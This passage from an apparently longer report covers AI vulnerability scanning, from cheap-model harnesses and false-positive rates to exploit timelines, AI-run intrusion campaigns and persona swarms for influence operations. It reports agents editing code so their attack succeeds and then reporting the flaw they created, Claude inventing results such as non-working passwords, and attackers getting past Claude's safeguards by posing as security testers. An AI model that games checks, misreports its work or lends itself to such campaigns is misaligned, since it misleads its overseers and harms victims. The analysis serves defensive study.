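The first reply came within two days from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort asked eight small or cheap models to assess the functions (short, named sections of a program) that contained the published flaws. Each model got one function and some background, such as the fact that the data came from the network, and had to answer in a single reply without tools.

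All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained the whole chain of mistakes, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 explained much of it. Fort graded the other six from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

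These results are weak evidence of how well the models can search for flaws, because the models didn't have to search. The prompts also contained hints, such as an instruction to consider the kind of arithmetic that causes the OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledged both points and called the results an upper bound on what the models could do unaided. He argued that a good harness narrows the search in the same way, so "a thousand adequate detectives" who look everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

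A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with six models, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repaired version as safe every time. Three raised a false alarm in all three runs. A model that reports a flaw in both versions can't tell safe code from unsafe code, so its perfect score on the original is only weak evidence that it can find flaws.

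### Reading 35,000 files for under $100

For the second reply, Fort, in *System Over Model*, built a scanner that had to manage without a person choosing the code. It handles every file in three stages:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, covering what it does and where outside data enters.
2. The model receives the file and the briefing and looks for flaws, with examples of common types in the prompt.
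3. The model reviews each reported flaw over several rounds, with text searches of the rest of the code as evidence, and a final request decides whether to keep it.

The scanner doesn't rank the files or run any code. Fort used it with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, to scan about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. That scan, another of the OpenBSD kernel and all the tests of other models cost under $100 together, so the FreeBSD scan cost less than 0.3 cents per file. An average Mythos run on OpenBSD cost about $20. The work was different, though, since a Mythos run could include hours of experiments and a working demonstration.

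Fort measured detection by running six models on the file with the FreeBSD flaw and on its repaired version. He later ran them on a file where the scanner had found a new bug.

| Model | Known flaw found | Repaired file: no false alarm about the flaw | New bug found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
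| GPT-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The harness clearly reduced false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B had wrongly flagged the repaired function in every run of the first test, but it never did so in the scanner. It did, however, miss the real flaw once there.

But three runs are very few. Two successes in three are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Three runs without a false alarm can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 350 false reports over 35,000 files. Fort also chose the file because he knew it contained the flaw. And he used the FreeBSD flaw, which every model had already recognised, rather than the OpenBSD one, which most of them had failed on.

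The full FreeBSD scan is better evidence, because nobody knew what it would find. Hundreds of reports survived the third stage. Fort sorted them by the model's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same file-sharing code where Mythos had found a flaw. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, and the FreeBSD security team was still assessing its severity when Fort wrote. Cheap runs of a weak model can find old bugs in a major operating system, but a person and stronger tools still had to pick them out.

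The simple scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full commercial system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some were missed by every model. Fort also expects the scanner to miss most complex logic flaws.

AISLE sells a harness that works with models from several companies, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that the harness matters more than the model. Anthropic has the opposite interest. But AISLE published the scanner's code, so outsiders could repeat the test.

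### What other testers found

Two security companies gave public models the whole file containing each flaw and got very different results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports tests in which five models had eight attempts each and were simply asked to find the vulnerability. No model fully identified either flaw, and Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, Opus identified two of that flaw's three components in seven attempts and all three in the eighth.

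In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first planned how to divide the file, and a separate agent then examined each piece. In this setup, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both found the FreeBSD flaw every time. On two other flaws Anthropic had published, both models gave at most a partial answer.

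The same model went from zero out of eight to three out of three on the OpenBSD flaw. The prompts, tools and scoring also differed, so dividing the file may not explain all of the change. But once someone had chosen the file, finding this flaw evidently did not require Mythos. Much of the cost lies in choosing the file. Vidoc Security spent up to $30 per file, so examining a thousand files this way could cost $30,000, 50% more than Anthropic's search.

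Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, also tried to find the flaw with public models, as he describes on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. His harness has agents keep a journal so that each new agent can start where the last one stopped. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness identified the flaw by reading the code but did not demonstrate it. Provos then reproduced the crash with Opus 4.6 and some manual steering.

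After improving the harness, Provos ran it on other software, where the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an unreported flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years. Investigating one codebase cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. A much smaller model he tried couldn't run the process at all, so even a good harness needs a model above some minimum quality.

### More runs and more false positives

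The closest test of AISLE's own scanner is *System Over Model, Tested*, in which a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar ran it on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. The test used two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and both missed the flaw at first. Gemma 4 31B cited a nonexistent safety check and dismissed the problem. GPT-OSS-20B described the flaw correctly in one of three review rounds, but its answers in the other two were uncertain, so the scanner dropped the finding.

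Repeating the runs reversed both results. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20B's finding survived review in 11 of 14 further tries. A single run is a poor test of a small model. But clearbluejar could limit the repeats to one file because he knew where the flaw was. Someone who didn't know would have to repeat the scan on every file and read the extra reports.

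Those reports were the bigger problem. Gemma's first scan kept 30 findings, and clearbluejar judged only one of them to be a real defect, unrelated to the known flaw. At that rate, 35,000 files would yield 21,000 findings, although network code probably produces more findings than other code. He then added a stage that had the model check whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. This cut the 30 findings to five, and in five tests on the known flaw, the model kept it every time. The whole experiment cost about $12, so the shortage was of people to check the findings rather than of compute.

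*Why Mythos doesn't matter for us*, by the security company Hacktron, reports tests of eight models on two recently discovered flaws in a program that handles logins. Opus 4.6 found the first flaw in all seven of its scans, at about $79 each. GPT-5.4-nano found it in one of ten, at about $2.80 each. If GPT-5.4-nano's true success rate is 10%, 20 scans would have an 88% chance of finding the flaw at least once, for $56, less than the price of one Opus scan.

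Repeated scans with a small model look worse once someone has to read the output. One Opus scan produced about 260 possible findings, while 20 GPT-5.4-nano scans would produce about 1,560, counting repeats. Hacktron checked only whether the two known flaws were among the findings and did not count false positives. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the first flaw in all ten scans, so more runs might not have helped it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did as well as the large models for about $3.70 a scan, though Hacktron suspects that it unintentionally tuned its prompts to that model during development.

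People also disagreed about whether repeated runs eventually find every flaw. Willison (2026) reports that Drew Breunig takes AISI's token-budget results to mean that security now resembles "proof of work", a contest that the side with more computing power wins. The programmer antirez disagrees. He argues that repeated runs of a model soon exhaust the different lines of thought it can follow, and that after that only a more intelligent model helps. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, this would make the chance of success per attempt practically zero.

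His example is the OpenBSD flaw. When he tried weak models on it, they named suspicious features of the code without understanding how these combine. A careless grader could count such an answer as a success. This happened in Semgrep's own test, where DeepSeek R1 got full marks from the automatic scoring for mentioning every component of the flaw, even though it had concluded that the code was safe. antirez also suggests that somewhat stronger models report this flaw less often than weak ones, because they guess less but still can't find the real problem.

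The evidence supports a limit of this kind for small models, but it also indicates that a model less capable than Mythos can pass it, since Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's runs. No test has yet shown a small model finding the flaw in a whole codebase without a hint.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Someone who wants to repair a program mainly needs to find its flaws, while an attacker also needs a working exploit. Most of AISLE's evidence concerns finding flaws. Fort asked small models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they gave plausible outlines, but he did not have them write or run an exploit. He accepts that a model like Mythos may be distinctly better than small models at building exploits.

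Anthropic's own tests show a larger gap in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. But an attacker can check whether an exploit works by running it, so one who could pay for several hundred attempts might get a working exploit from Opus 4.6.

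In another test, each model got one run from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and its smaller relative Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five severity classes, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Only Mythos reached the most severe class, taking complete control of the program on ten targets. More runs of Opus might well have matched Mythos on crashes, where the gap was about twofold, but there is much less reason to think they would have matched it on complete takeovers.

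Extra runs did not get Mythos Preview past every obstacle either. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did combine several flaws to let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

### A better model or $100 million of searching

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos.

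Epoch AI found no comparable test of discovery that was still difficult for models, so it looked at the number of vulnerabilities reported in practice. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Mythos had arrived with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Several of the companies that praised Mythos had also received free credits. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. Both save human time, the resource that the small-model scans used up fastest.

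Part of this evidence came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was of low severity. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI took this to mean that earlier AI systems had already found everything Mythos could have found.

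They had not found everything. According to AISLE (2026), Stenberg's account of the Mythos result prompted many others to search curl, and a later release listed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever, including six from AISLE. In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that AISLE then submitted 29 findings, and that curl accepted six of them within days as low-severity vulnerabilities. Fort doesn't say which models AISLE used or how much computation, so we can't tell from the result whether AISLE had a better harness or searched for longer.

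Curl's experience also shows how much the false-positive rate depends on what counts as a false positive. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, without saying which model had found them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all and one as completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The false-positive rate was 9% counting only reports with no real bug behind them and 89% counting everything that wasn't a vulnerability, though curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as one.

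### A comparison at equal cost

To settle the dispute, testers would have to give each side the same budget and the same code, using a version too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. They would have to provide no hints and count every false positive. Maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which system produced them, and the testers would record how long this took. The testers would also need to try several budgets, since a cheap scanner might do better than its rival at $100 but worse at $20,000.

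None of the existing tests meets all these conditions. Anthropic's test with 7,000 starting points comes close, because every model worked on the same code, but it gave each model the same number of runs rather than the same budget. If Mythos costs five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, as Fort assumed, Opus should have had five runs at each starting point.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers a type of web flaw that lets users reach records they have no right to see. Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 set-ups by share of known flaws found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. But Semgrep scored Mythos differently from the others, and the version tested was looking for many types of flaw at once.

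The comparison has to include the work of checking reports, as a rough calculation shows. For the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, AISLE's scanner could read a kernel at least 200 times. If each pass had a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw, 200 passes would have an 87% chance of finding it at least once. But if 300 reports remained after each pass, someone would have to sort through 60,000, many of them duplicates, and only one or two might describe the real flaw.

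## One operator, many targets: the WordPress plugin sweep and AI-run intrusions

Experts had searched the OpenBSD and FreeBSD kernels for decades, so few easy flaws were left in them. Someone who doesn't care which program has the flaw can spend the same money searching thousands of less carefully written programs. In 2026, security researchers did this with plugins for WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites. Plugins add features such as a shop or a contact form to a site. There are more than a million of them, and many have a single volunteer maintainer and no budget for security.

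### Three hundred flaws in three days

Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security built their scanner in three days. Agents read a plugin's code and listed possible flaws. The scanner then installed the plugin on a fresh test website and tested each suspected flaw through a web browser. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* reports that 72 hours of scanning found more than 300 critical zero-days, and that the researchers checked every one by hand.

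The sweep used about 222 million tokens, slightly more than two of AISI's longest attempts on a simulated network combined. Steven Yu of TrendAI put the average cost of finding a vulnerability at about $20, or some $6,000 for 300. That figure does not cover breaking into a chosen website. Yu warned that it depends heavily on the quality of the code, and that better-maintained software might not give the same results at this cost.

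Yu called human review the main bottleneck, even though the automatic browser test had already removed more than 80% of the false positives. Checking one flaw by hand took 30 to 60 minutes, so checking 300 took 150 to 300 hours, or roughly four to eight weeks of full-time work for one person. If that person is paid $50 an hour, checking costs $25 to $50 per flaw, which is more than the computing costs.

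The sweep's 95 tasks produced about three flaws each on average, so a single run was already productive and further runs mostly extended the search to more code. A weaker model might have found many of the same flaws, since plugin code is often poor, but probably not all of them. One agent worked out without guidance that it could force a plugin back to an older version and attack the flaws in that version. Agents got stuck when a test needed a working payment account or a code sent by text message, which more runs don't provide.

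One deep search can matter more than hundreds of shallow ones. In July 2026 a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to examine the WordPress core, the part that every WordPress site runs. The company's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the model took about ten hours and $25 of compute to find a way for an anonymous attacker to run code on a site. It was the first such flaw in the core for almost a decade. The search cost about as much as finding one plugin flaw, but the flaw affected hundreds of millions of websites.

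Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, has used a similar scanner for longer and on more varied code. Its agents map the codebase, find where outside data enters, propose possible flaws, then argue over whether each one is real. A consultant reviews the map before the search begins and reproduces every confirmed flaw at the end. According to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, the tool produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. It found more than 100 severe flaws in one two-day investigation, which people then verified.

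Mandiant's 100 flaws come from a single investigation and its findings from all ten months, so dividing one figure by the other doesn't give a success rate. The investigation shows why speed matters to a defender. Someone had stolen a company's source code and could have searched it for flaws with a similar tool.

### How many reports a person has to read

False alarms can far outnumber real findings, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose a scanner reads 35,000 files, of which one in 1,000 has a serious flaw. It catches 70% of the flawed files and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound ones. It then reports about 24 of the 35 flawed files and about 350 of the 34,965 sound ones, so only about one report in 15 is real.

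The same result follows from a short formula for the odds that a reported file is really flawed:

odds after the report = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Before the scan, the odds that a file is flawed are 1 to 999. A flag from the scanner multiplies them by 0.70/0.01, or 70, which gives about 1 to 14. The same scanner would be very useful on code where one file in 20 is flawed, because the odds would start at 1 to 19 and end at nearly 4 to 1. This helps explain why plugins are good targets for a sweep.

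The table compares four cases, assuming that a person needs 45 minutes per report, the middle of Yu's range.

| Case (invented rates) | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Checking time per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 24 | 350 | 11.5 hours |
| Three scans, all reports kept | 34 | 1,040 | 24 hours |
| One scan, then an automatic proof | 22 | 3 or 4 | 52 minutes |
| One scan of worse code (one file in 20 flawed) | 1,225 | 330 | 57 minutes |

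Three scans find ten more flaws than one scan, if their errors are independent, but they also add about 690 false alarms. Each extra flaw takes about 55 hours of checking. PentesterLab (2026) describes a real test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Combining the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models, but also produced more findings to check.

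The third case adds a step in which an agent must demonstrate each flaw, for example by crashing the program. If this works for 90% of the real flaws and 1% of the false alarms, it multiplies the odds that a report is real by another 90, and the person has about 26 reports to read instead of 374. A crash is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. A vote among repeated runs of the same model would remove fewer false alarms, because the runs share mistakes, as Fort's test on the repaired FreeBSD function showed.

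Such a proof works for memory errors but not for most logic flaws. Czarniak (2026) explains why in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a Mandiant guide. Whether a user should be able to open a certain record, for example, depends on what the company intended, which may not be clear from the code. If the agent's attempt fails, the agent can't tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the attempt was badly made. Most flaws in business software are of this kind, so the numbers in the first row of the table may be closer to what many companies face.

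Agents also produce false proofs. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), from the large internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that an agent will sometimes edit the program so that its attack works, and then report the flaw it created. Cloudflare therefore runs every proof on an untouched copy of the code and treats a finding without a working proof as fake. A different model from the one that found the flaw then judges it, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

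Cloudflare's own figures show that much work remains even after good filtering. Its scanner produced 20,799 raw findings across 128 code repositories, of which about 12,057 passed validation. Another scanner raised the total to 13,841. Removing 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were misdirected or low-risk left 7,245 for engineers to act on. Each came with a test and a draft repair, but even half an hour of review per finding would take about 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work. The search was also incomplete, since a single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together.

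### What the maintainers receive

The effect on software maintainers is easiest to see at curl, whose small team had long paid bug bounties, or rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received a growing number of AI-generated reports that described no real flaw. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but according to the Linux news site LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning accounts didn't work either, because people could open new ones. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

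The junk then disappeared, but the workload grew. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good. Curl confirmed 15 to 16% of the reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood, and many of the rest described ordinary bugs. By late May, Stenberg said, more than one report was arriving per day, four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). At these rates, the team confirms about one vulnerability a week and has to examine five or six other reports to find it.

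curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the team could work on features again. But there were still flaws to fix, and for October the team prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities. They brought it forward by a few weeks because one was rated high, only the third at that level since 2021.

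Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had far more people to deal with the reports. The first batch came from Anthropic, which used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files in two weeks. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes, and while the researchers were confirming and submitting it, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026). Mozilla then asked for all the findings at once. Of the 112 reports, 22 were security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. The other 90 or so were real bugs but did not concern security (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

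Mozilla went on to build its own harness. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of these, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla saved some of their time by assuming memory errors were exploitable and fixing them without checking.

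Both the model and the harness contributed to this jump. Mozilla had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find flaws just by reading the code, but they raised too many false alarms to use at scale. The new harness tests every suspected flaw, and it found many serious ones with Opus 4.6 before Mozilla had access to Mythos. Mozilla never ran the old models in the new harness, so we can't tell how many flaws a weak model would have found if it had been run more times and its findings had been properly tested.

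Outside researchers use similar tools, and some found flaws just before Mozilla's own scanners did. Mozilla now gives its internal tools seven days to find new flaws before outsiders can earn a reward for them. It also pays only for reports with a simple test that reproduces the problem, which shifts the work of checking from the maintainers to the person who ran the model.

### The PHP flaws and the spread of a fix

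A fix protects a computer only after someone has installed it. In October 2026, installing fixes became urgent for PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits. The flaws were already known, so a wider search would not have made the difference. The change was that people had become able to exploit them, and models have differed more in this ability than in finding flaws.

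The PHP developers released fixes on 21 October. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October and mass activity began shortly after the release. This timing is not unusual, since Mandiant calculates that attackers begin to exploit a vulnerability on average seven days before a fix exists, according to Czarniak. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time can skew this average earlier, but it means that even an immediate update is often too late.

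Many servers ran a version of PHP that had no fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists fixed releases for PHP 8.2 to 8.5 and none for 8.1 or older, so anyone running an older version has to move to a newer one, which may break their website. PHP is also built into routers, storage devices and office equipment that owners rarely update. The project that maintains PHP has one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

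The feared wave of break-ins did not come in the first weeks. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria found evidence of attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches, and the published exploits didn't work. Calif and another company, Trail of Bits, kept their working exploits private. The flaws were hard to exploit, which gave owners time to update.

That protection ends as soon as a working exploit gets out. Ordinary software can then try it on every server on the internet without further use of an AI model. The number of victims then depends on how many servers still lack the fix, and hardly at all on the number of model copies. Attacks on the July flaw in the WordPress core began within hours of the fix, according to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in*. WordPress had forced sites to update automatically,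 but PHP's developers cannot do that for most of the servers that run PHP.

### Two campaigns by real attackers

Two accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe attackers who used commercial models to break into many organisations. One attacker had state backing and considerable skill, while the other had little skill of their own.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. In September 2025 the group directed copies of Claude at roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be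 security staff testing their clients' defences. Anthropic banned their accounts after it noticed the activity.

In Anthropic's example of one intrusion, the model worked for one to four hours, and then a person reviewed the result for two to ten minutes. If this is typical, one operator could supervise at least six intrusions at once, and possibly dozens. Copies of the model therefore replaced most of the staff that a campaign of this size would otherwise need. They did not make any single break-in more likely, because each target had a separate operation.

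The operators also had to check every result Claude reported, because it often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attacks succeeded against only a handful of 30 targets, and the limit seems to have been the model's reliability rather than the supply of compute.

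The 80 to 90% estimate warrants caution. Anthropic inferred the model's role partly from the speed of the requests, which reached several per second, but ordinary scripts can be just as fast. The attackers relied mostly on standard hacking tools that anyone can download, so existing software, directed by the model, did part of the work that the estimate credits to AI. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the harness. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, and it named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could compare with their own records.

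The other campaign reached many more targets with much less skill. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, about 15 a day, in more than 55 countries. These devices guard the entrance to a company's network. In several organisations, the attacker then took the complete database of user passwords. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which often precedes a ransom demand.

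All 600 break-ins went through firewall management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step. None used a software flaw. The attacker had at least two commercial AI models plan the operation and write so many programs for it that one would normally suspect a well-funded development team. The attacker's own notes describe repeated failures against well-protected networks, after which the attacker moved on to easier ones.

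AWS does not estimate how much of the work AI did, and the number of targets is less meaningful here because the scanning programs, once a model had written them, could run on any number of firewalls without it. People were also guessing passwords in bulk long before language models existed, so a more skilled attacker could have done the same without AI. The figure of 600 counts devices, some of which belonged to the same organisation, and the number of attempts is unknown. AWS has better evidence than Anthropic about how the attacker worked, because the attacker left plans, code and victims' data on an unprotected server.

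A weaker model would probably have been enough for most of this campaign, since a few competent scripts carried out most of it. More runs of the same model might not have helped much with the break-ins that failed. The attacker couldn't adapt the model's plans when they didn't fit the conditions on a network, and the targeted services were often already patched.

### Whether mass scanning favours defenders

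Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that cheap scanning will eventually favour defenders. Software has a finite number of flaws. When only human experts could find the difficult ones, an attacker could spend months looking for one, while a defender had to find them all. If machines can find every flaw that people can, defenders can find and fix all of them. Mozilla reports that it has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, but says Firefox still has more flaws to find.

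How long this takes depends on how many flaws there are. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose a program has N flaws and each search finds, and removes, the same share q of those that remain. The first search finds n₁ = qN and the second finds n₂ = q(N − n₁), which is n₁(1 − q). Solving for N gives

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

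If one search finds 80 flaws and the next finds 60 more, the program started with about 320, and each search finds a quarter of what is left. After ten searches, about 18 remain. If the searches instead find 800 and 720, the program started with about 8,000, and about 2,800 remain after ten. Both examples are hypothetical, but Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, believe real software is closer to the second. The method tends to underestimate the total because it relies on all flaws being equally easy to find, and those left after each search are mostly harder to find.

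An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program has 100 flaws, the defender finds and fixes 90% of them, and an attacker finds each flaw with a probability of 20%. If the two searches are independent, each flaw has a 2% chance of being known only to the attacker. The chance that the attacker has at least one is then

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%.

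With ten flaws instead of 100, the attacker's chance of finding at least one that the defender missed is 18%. But two scans with the same model aren't independent, and the attacker's is likely to miss the flaws that the defender's missed. If the attacker's chance of finding each of those falls from 20% to 2%, the chance of finding at least one is also about 18% with 100 flaws. Scanning first therefore protects well against attackers with an equal or weaker model, but much less against those with a better one. This is the case for giving defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

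Finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if someone also fixes it. Aggarwal and Singh report that the finalists in a US government contest for automatic repair systems found 86% of the planted flaws but patched only 68%. Even Cloudflare, which controls its own servers, needs about five days to deploy a critical fix and 15 to 20 days to deploy others. An attacker doesn't have to sort duplicate reports, test a fix or persuade customers to update. The attacker can also test an exploit on a real target, though a failed attempt may reveal the attack.

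Defenders have won at least one such race. In May 2026 Google announced that it had caught criminals with an exploit, apparently developed with AI, for a previously unknown flaw. According to Apostol, in *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit*, they planned to break into many systems through a common administration tool, but Google found the flaw before they could use it. In the essay *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Google executive deSouza (2026) expects that code will become harder to exploit than ever once developers scan it routinely, but that the period until then will be dangerous.

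The evidence supports Mozilla's optimism for products like Firefox, which have paid staff and automatic updates. The evidence is much weaker for a plugin with one volunteer or an old PHP server its owner has forgotten, because a scan of their code mainly helps whoever acts on the results. Scanning source code would not have prevented the 600 firewall break-ins, which the owners could have stopped with a second login step.

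## Networks of AI personas in influence operations

An influence operation tries to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran one on Twitter, with staff posting from false accounts. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and later studies found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) attributes the operation's limited reach to human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, and argues that language models remove those limits.

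Their paper, published in *Science*, makes an argument about what could happen and doesn't report an experiment. It describes "swarms" of thousands of personas, invented people who each have an account, a history and a way of writing. Agents would run the personas to pursue a shared goal, much as teams of agents work together on technical tasks. But unlike a hacker, the operator would have no good way to check whether an attempt had worked, because nothing shows directly that a post has changed someone's mind.

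### From false accounts to a false majority

One operator could coordinate thousands of personas, changing the story for all of them at once and letting each adapt it to its surroundings. This takes many accounts but few running copies of a model, because a persona is mostly a text file with a biography and a record of past posts. When a persona is due to post, ordinary software can send its file to any free copy, which writes the post and moves on to the next persona.

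The personas then have to get into real communities. Agents would map who follows whom, work out what a group believes and write posts that its members like, so that real people start to follow the personas. Reading uses most of the tokens at this stage, and the amount of reading grows with the number of communities.

To stay in an online group, the personas have to look unrelated. Platforms have usually caught false accounts by looking for activity too similar to be a coincidence, such as the same text from many users. A model can write one claim in a thousand ways, and software can vary the photos and posting times. An inexpensive model writes well enough for this, as long as it makes no obvious mistakes in the group's language.

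Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to run millions of small experiments, in which personas try several versions of a message and spread the one that gets the best response. The paper accepts that this requires measurable feedback, and the amount required is large. To detect a difference d between two response rates that average p, an operator needs roughly this many viewers for each version (at the usual statistical standards):

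n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

If 2.0% of viewers respond to one version of a text and 2.2% to the other, detecting the difference takes about 82,000 viewers per version. If the rates are 2% and 4%, about 1,200 per version are enough. A swarm can therefore find big improvements quickly, but it can write far more versions than it has viewers to test for small ones.

Finally, the personas stay in a group for months or years and gradually shift its discussion. A few instances can keep them all active, so the operator mainly needs accounts that last that long.

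All this could produce what the paper calls synthetic consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable when those others think independently. Suppose each person is right about some yes-or-no question 60% of the time. The odds that one person is right are then 1.5 to 1, and if ten independent people agree, the odds that they are right are 1.5^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1. If one operator runs all ten accounts, their agreement is worth one opinion at most, but readers who don't know this will treat it as ten. This part of the argument depends on the number of personas, because one persona can't look like a majority however well it writes.

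Some of the other harms in the paper don't require a wide audience. Thousands of personas could harass one journalist or politician, who will probably see the messages because they arrive as replies. The victim may leave public life before anyone establishes that the outrage was false. Swarms could also fill the web with invented discussion that later models learn from. If people suspect that much of what they read online is artificial, they may retreat to private channels, so an operator may even gain from being caught.

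### What investigators have caught

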